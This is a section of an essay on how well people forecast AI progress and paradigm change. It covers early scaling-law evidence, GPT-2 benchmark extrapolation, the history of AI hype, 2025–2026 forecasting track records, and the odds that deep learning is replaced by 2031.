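| Sutskever, on missing ideas | Unchanged with reasons | Said in 2018 and again in 2025 that something fundamental was missing |
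| Hassabis, on the number of breakthroughs | Silent change | From six to twelve down to one or two, without listing those in between |
| Google, on separate laboratories | Silent change | Merged them without saying that any scientific view had changed |

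## What the record says about forecasting a change of paradigm

Some people were right about deep learning years before most of their colleagues. If they had a method, forecasters could use it to predict the next change. Otherwise, forecasters can learn much less from their success, because so many groups were guessing that at least one was likely to be right by chance.

### How often luck looks like foresight

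The scale-alone, same-paradigm, hybrid and replacement readings cover nearly every way AGI could arrive, so somebody was bound to pick the right one. A camp has to be right about several things at once to distinguish its forecast from a lucky guess.

When several groups make predictions, at least one will quite often be right on several questions by chance. Suppose each group of researchers tosses one coin to predict whether neural networks will remain the main method, another for whether text or games will be the way forward, and a third for whether progress will be fast. Each group has a one-in-eight chance of getting all three right. With n independent groups, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (7/8)ⁿ, which is 49% for five groups, 74% for ten and 93% for twenty.

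The real camps did no better than this. In 2018 the believers at OpenAI were right about networks but expected too much from games, and LeCun was right about unlabelled data but expected that data to be video. The best score any camp could claim was about two out of three, and someone tossing a coin would get at least two right half the time. If five groups tossed coins, the chance that at least one would do that well is 97%.

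A run of successes would be better evidence of skill. Suppose one group in ten has a method that picks the right answer out of four 90% of the time, while the others pick at random. The chance that a group has the method rises from 10% to 29% after one correct answer, 59% after two, and 84% after three. But the first AGI will arrive only once, so nobody can build up a run of correct predictions about what it will be made of. The reasons people gave at the time are therefore better evidence of skill than the fact that they were right.

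Legg extrapolated the growth of computing power, a method anyone could have copied, but he expected the algorithms to come from neuroscience. Sutskever's reason was that one simple training method kept working on new problems. That is a good reason, but supporters of other methods had also seen early successes. Aaronson still knows of no principle that would have predicted the rise of neural networks, and there may not be one, though a relevant measurement existed by the end of 2017.

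### What a careful reader could have known before 2020

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu retrained leading networks for four kinds of task on slices of the same data, each about twice the size of the one before. For each slice, they looked for the network size that did best. The experiments used about 50 years of combined processor time.

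In every field the error followed a power law, ε = αm^β, where m is the amount of training data, α is a constant and β is a negative exponent. On such a curve, each tenfold increase in data cuts the error by the same percentage. The table below lists the measured exponents, and its last two columns are calculated from them.

| Task | Exponent β | Fall in error with ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
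|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | −0.309 | 51% | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 14% | 36,000 times |

Theory had mostly suggested exponents of −0.5 or −1, so error fell more slowly with added data than theorists expected, but it fell very predictably. Better designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. For example, two quite different recurrent networks had almost the same slope for predicting words. In the character experiments, a different training algorithm lowered the error by about 5% throughout. On such a flat curve, the same reduction would otherwise take about 1.7 times as much data.

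A careful reader in early 2018 could have inferred that networks would keep improving with more data, at a predictable rate and without new ideas. This was a much better reason for optimism than a victory at Dota 2, and the evidence for it was public while Marcus and others were writing that progress in the field might be slowing.

The same reader would probably have picked the wrong field. Language had the flattest curves, and Hestness and colleagues wrote that language models would need significantly more data to improve significantly. Images and speech looked far more promising. But people had to label the images and transcribe the speech, whereas the web is full of text that needs no labels. LeCun had been making the general point about unlabelled data since 2016. Anyone could have connected language models' need for data with the supply of unlabelled text, though hardly anyone seems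 to have done so in print before GPT-2.

There were also reasons to doubt that the curve would continue. The experiments with word-level language models used at most 40% of a dataset of about a billion words, and GPT-3 later trained on several hundred times as much text. The largest runs had higher error than the curve implied, although more careful tuning closed much of the gap. Hestness and colleagues expected every curve to flatten eventually, once only unavoidable error remained, but they couldn't say when that would happen.

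Other researchers had found similar patterns. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) cites several earlier papers that reported power laws, and describes the Baidu results as strikingly consistent. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020) extended the Baidu results to the number of parameters and the amount of computation, but came out just too late for this debate. Its acknowledgements thank Christiano and Sutskever, among others, for discussions and comments on drafts, so a few of the believers saw this evidence before it was public.

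*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, provided a second public set of measurements, covering four sizes of GPT-2 from 117 million to 1,542 million parameters. One test, LAMBADA, measures how often a model predicts the last word of a passage that people can complete only if they have read much of the preceding text. The models scored 46.0%, 55.5%, 60.1% and 63.2%, from smallest to largest. Even the largest still had more to learn from its training text, which suggested that a bigger model would do better.

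Radford and colleagues called the gains across tasks "log-linear", meaning that each doubling in size adds about the same amount. On LAMBADA the gains were shrinking, from about 6 points per doubling to 4 and then 3. If 3 points per doubling had continued up to GPT-3's size, the score would have reached about 84%. If the gains had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have stopped at about 71%. GPT-3 scored 76% with no examples and 86% with a few, in a slightly different version of the test. So a reader could have made a decent forecast of the score by hand fifteen months ahead.

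That reader could not have known from the curves that GPT-3 would learn new tasks from its prompt, or that showing it a few examples would help so much. Loss is an average over all the words in a text, so a forecast that it will fall by 10% doesn't specify whether the model will get better at punctuation or arithmetic. The curves also didn't show that reinforcement learning would later raise scores on hard problems with almost no change in loss, or that investors would pay for any of this.

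Some people guessed well anyway. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a February 2019 blog post in which Alexander predicted that GPT-2 would fail to add 4,008 and 2,006. He thought a very similar program with a thousand times more data and computing power would succeed, because it would learn the pattern in sentences about sums. Larger language models did learn to add such numbers. Alexander reasoned from what GPT-2 had already learned, such as counting to five, and this turned out to be a better guide to abilities than the loss.

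But a post that somebody still remembers after seven years is a highly selected example. Häggström had also misremembered it as being about the Riemann hypothesis, and found on rereading it that Alexander had written about P versus NP.

### Whether earlier hype was a reason for doubt

Many sceptics in those years argued that people should discount new promises of thinking machines because AI researchers had made such promises before and failed to deliver. Muehlhauser (2016) examined this argument for Open Philanthropy by reading histories of the field and tracking down the original forecasts.

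He found only one period, from 1956 to about 1973, when leading researchers seriously expected human-level AI within a few decades. Later writers often exaggerate the optimism of even that period. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article was careless, for example calling Alan Turing "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% thought human-level AI was more than 50 years away, and only 27% thought it would take 20 years or less.

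The AI boom of the early 1980s centered on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to narrow problems such as configuring computer orders. Muehlhauser knew of only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn each other against promising too much.

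The argument from hype therefore rests on one failed wave of optimism about general AI, or two if one counts the expert systems. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for cases with very little data, puts the chance of success after n straight failures at 1/(n + 2), which is 33% after one failure and 25% after two. The formula is crude and treats the waves as similar attempts, although the first two relied mostly on hand-written rules. Even so, someone who fully accepted the argument should have given the deep learning optimists a chance of about one in four, far more than many sceptics did.

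The collection of old forecasts was also a poor sample. Of the 65 that Muehlhauser analysed, 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser advised against drawing strong conclusions from the forecasts.

The sceptics who impressed Muehlhauser had studied the methods they criticised. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a report on the AI programs of the time, and Muehlhauser judged its criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Marcus's ten concerns about deep learning belong to the same tradition. Several have since turned out to be wrong, but they were specific enough to test, unlike a general suspicion of hype.

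In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new kind of computer whose individual components had no easily described job. This is a fair description of a neural network. Two years later he wrote that he didn't expect spectacular results from simulated networks of neurons within the next decade or two, and he was right. He also explained that technological forecasts fail because people extend past trends and cannot foresee "the great and sudden mutations in scientific evolution", so they predict faster trains and dismiss aeroplanes as fanciful.

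Muehlhauser guessed that if he had spent more than 40 hours studying in the 1960s, he would probably have come to agree with Shannon. He admits he can't really know, since he can't read the old reports without knowing what happened next.

### Whether forecasters have improved

Forecasters now have more data than in 2016, and some of them score themselves in public. Todd joined the LEAP forecasting panel in August 2025 and expected more progress than most of its members, but his forecasts for mathematics and programming were still far too low. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, at first made the opposite mistake in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress published in April 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With more data, they raised this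 estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

| Forecast | Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
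| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified score | *AI 2027* | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | *AI 2027* | $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as more like a rise from 10% to 12%, but if a score grows by a constant factor, it takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or GDP.

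The AI Futures Project revised its dates several times in 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated programmer had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) hardly changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but wrote that better models and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident".

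Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

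The group's forecasts were too fast for 2025 and too slow for 2026, so they don't seem to have a consistent bias that readers could correct for. Events with a 4% probability do happen, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Still, the group became more confident just before its largest surprise. It deserves credit for publishing numbers precise enough to be proved wrong and for listing possible reasons for its model's errors.

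Mathematics produced the largest errors. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each) in about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and a colleague announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the same day as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

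Almost nobody's forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was close either. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. Häggström reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested 2050 as the date for a solution about a month before the proof. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which Claude gave the attempt at a proof a 0.05% chance of working within 40 days and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

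In November 2025, 21 forecasters on Metaculus still put the proof at December 2059. Just before the announcement, the forecast on the site's main question about the hypothesis was about 2035. These are two separate questions, so they aren't a clean series, but the forecast moved about 24 years closer in twelve months. If forecasters have good reason to think their next revision will go in the same direction as the last, they should make it immediately. Forecasts barely moved on a smaller Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which is about an AI solving any of the Millennium problems by itself. The median was December 2035 with 17 forecasters and June 2035 with 20.

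All these forecasts are about how fast progress happens within a paradigm. A person can be wrong by decades about the speed and still be right about the paradigm. In the same month that Metaculus users expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unresolved until 2059, another group of users on the site put a 95% probability on the first AGI being based on deep learning. Nobody has shown that forecasters have become better or worse at predicting a change of paradigm, because none has happened since deep learning took over.

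### Rules for the next forecast

The record supports keeping forecasts of what machines will do separate from forecasts of how they will do it. Chollet combined them in 2017, and his mistake about networks also spoiled his forecast of automatic programming. Respondents to the 2016 survey could be right about poker without knowing what kind of program would win. Hinton was right about deep learning but inferred too much from that about hospitals. The two kinds of forecast can't be fully separated, since StarCraft and Angry Birds stayed unfinished partly because laboratories had moved on to language models.

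Forecasters should also write down in advance what would count as a new paradigm. Hinton did so when he named backpropagation as the thing to throw away, but Brooks left his "next big thing" vague enough that he could later claim language models for it. A sentence from Brooks in 2018 saying whether a new kind of neural network would qualify could have removed the ambiguity.

A trend that has held over many orders of magnitude deserves a lot of weight if it describes a measured relationship, but much less if it depends on a growing budget. Loss curves continued far beyond the range that Hestness and colleagues measured. OpenAI's "AI and compute" trend had held over a 300,000-fold increase, but it broke almost as soon as OpenAI published it. Computing power could keep growing tenfold a year only if somebody paid for it, and that soon became unaffordable. A loss curve doesn't depend on spending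 in this way, because it describes how well a network does with a given amount of data and computation, regardless of who pays for them or when.

Even a measured relationship is weaker evidence when nobody knows its cause. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes the cause of these laws as an open question. One popular explanation is that networks inherit the power laws from their data. Text contains many power laws, including Zipf's law, by which the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. Without an agreed explanation, nobody can calculate where the curve will end. The curve can also improve, as it did in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times as fast as before.

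Research planning is easier than forecasting, because a funder doesn't have to pick a single winner. Suppose a funder gives probability p to deep learning leading to AGI and 1 − p to something else. Suppose also that the funder thinks research would be equally valuable in either case and expects each doubling of a budget to add the same amount of value. If a share x of the money goes to preparing for deep learning, the expected value is p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x) plus a constant, and it is highest when x = p. Under these assumptions, a funder who gave deep learning a 30% chance in 2016 should have spent 30% of the money preparing for it.

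The rule could work even if few people thought deep learning likely, and Christiano's research proved useful although he had claimed only that the chance was above 10%. But it suits a whole field better than a small team. MIRI tried to run two programmes at once and soon cut back the one that better matched later systems. Open Philanthropy could support both MIRI and OpenAI and leave each to specialise.

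### Whether deep learning will be replaced

The question that divided researchers in 2018 remains open in a different form, since something may still replace deep learning. A forecast needs a criterion and a date. A reasonable criterion for replacement is that one of the three most capable general AI systems would keep most of its abilities without the parts trained by gradient descent, and the date could be the end of 2031. A JEPA would not count, since it also learns by gradient descent, and neither would a language model with a better harness. A large network trained by evolution would count. Some people will dislike that, but they can object now, before anyone knows the outcome.

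Deep learning has been the leading method for about 14 years, counting from the ImageNet contest of 2012. If the present is a random moment in its time as the leading method, the chance that it keeps the lead for at least another t years is 14/(14 + t). For five years that gives 74%, so the chance that another method replaces it within five years is 26%.

Several facts support a lower number. Loss is still falling, and no rival to deep learning is close. Deep learning existed for decades before it became dominant, so a successor that will dominate by 2031 has probably already appeared in papers. It would also have to overtake systems that companies spend many billions of dollars a year improving.

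On the other hand, researchers have never had AI systems that could do much of the searching for them. Häggström quotes Soares's reply to people who suggested that the Riemann hypothesis had simply been easier than expected. Soares granted this, but thought that radically more efficient AI algorithms might also be "easier than expected" to find. If AI takes over most AI research in 2027, the next five years could contain far more attempts at a replacement than the last fifty. A 10% to 20% probability of a replacement by the end of 2031 seems reasonable, though the upper figure is quite uncertain.

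This number is compatible with almost any date for AGI. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and such a system would almost certainly be a trained network. It might then design a successor that works on a different principle. The believers of 2018 would then have been right that the first AGI would use deep learning, even though deep learning was replaced soon afterwards.
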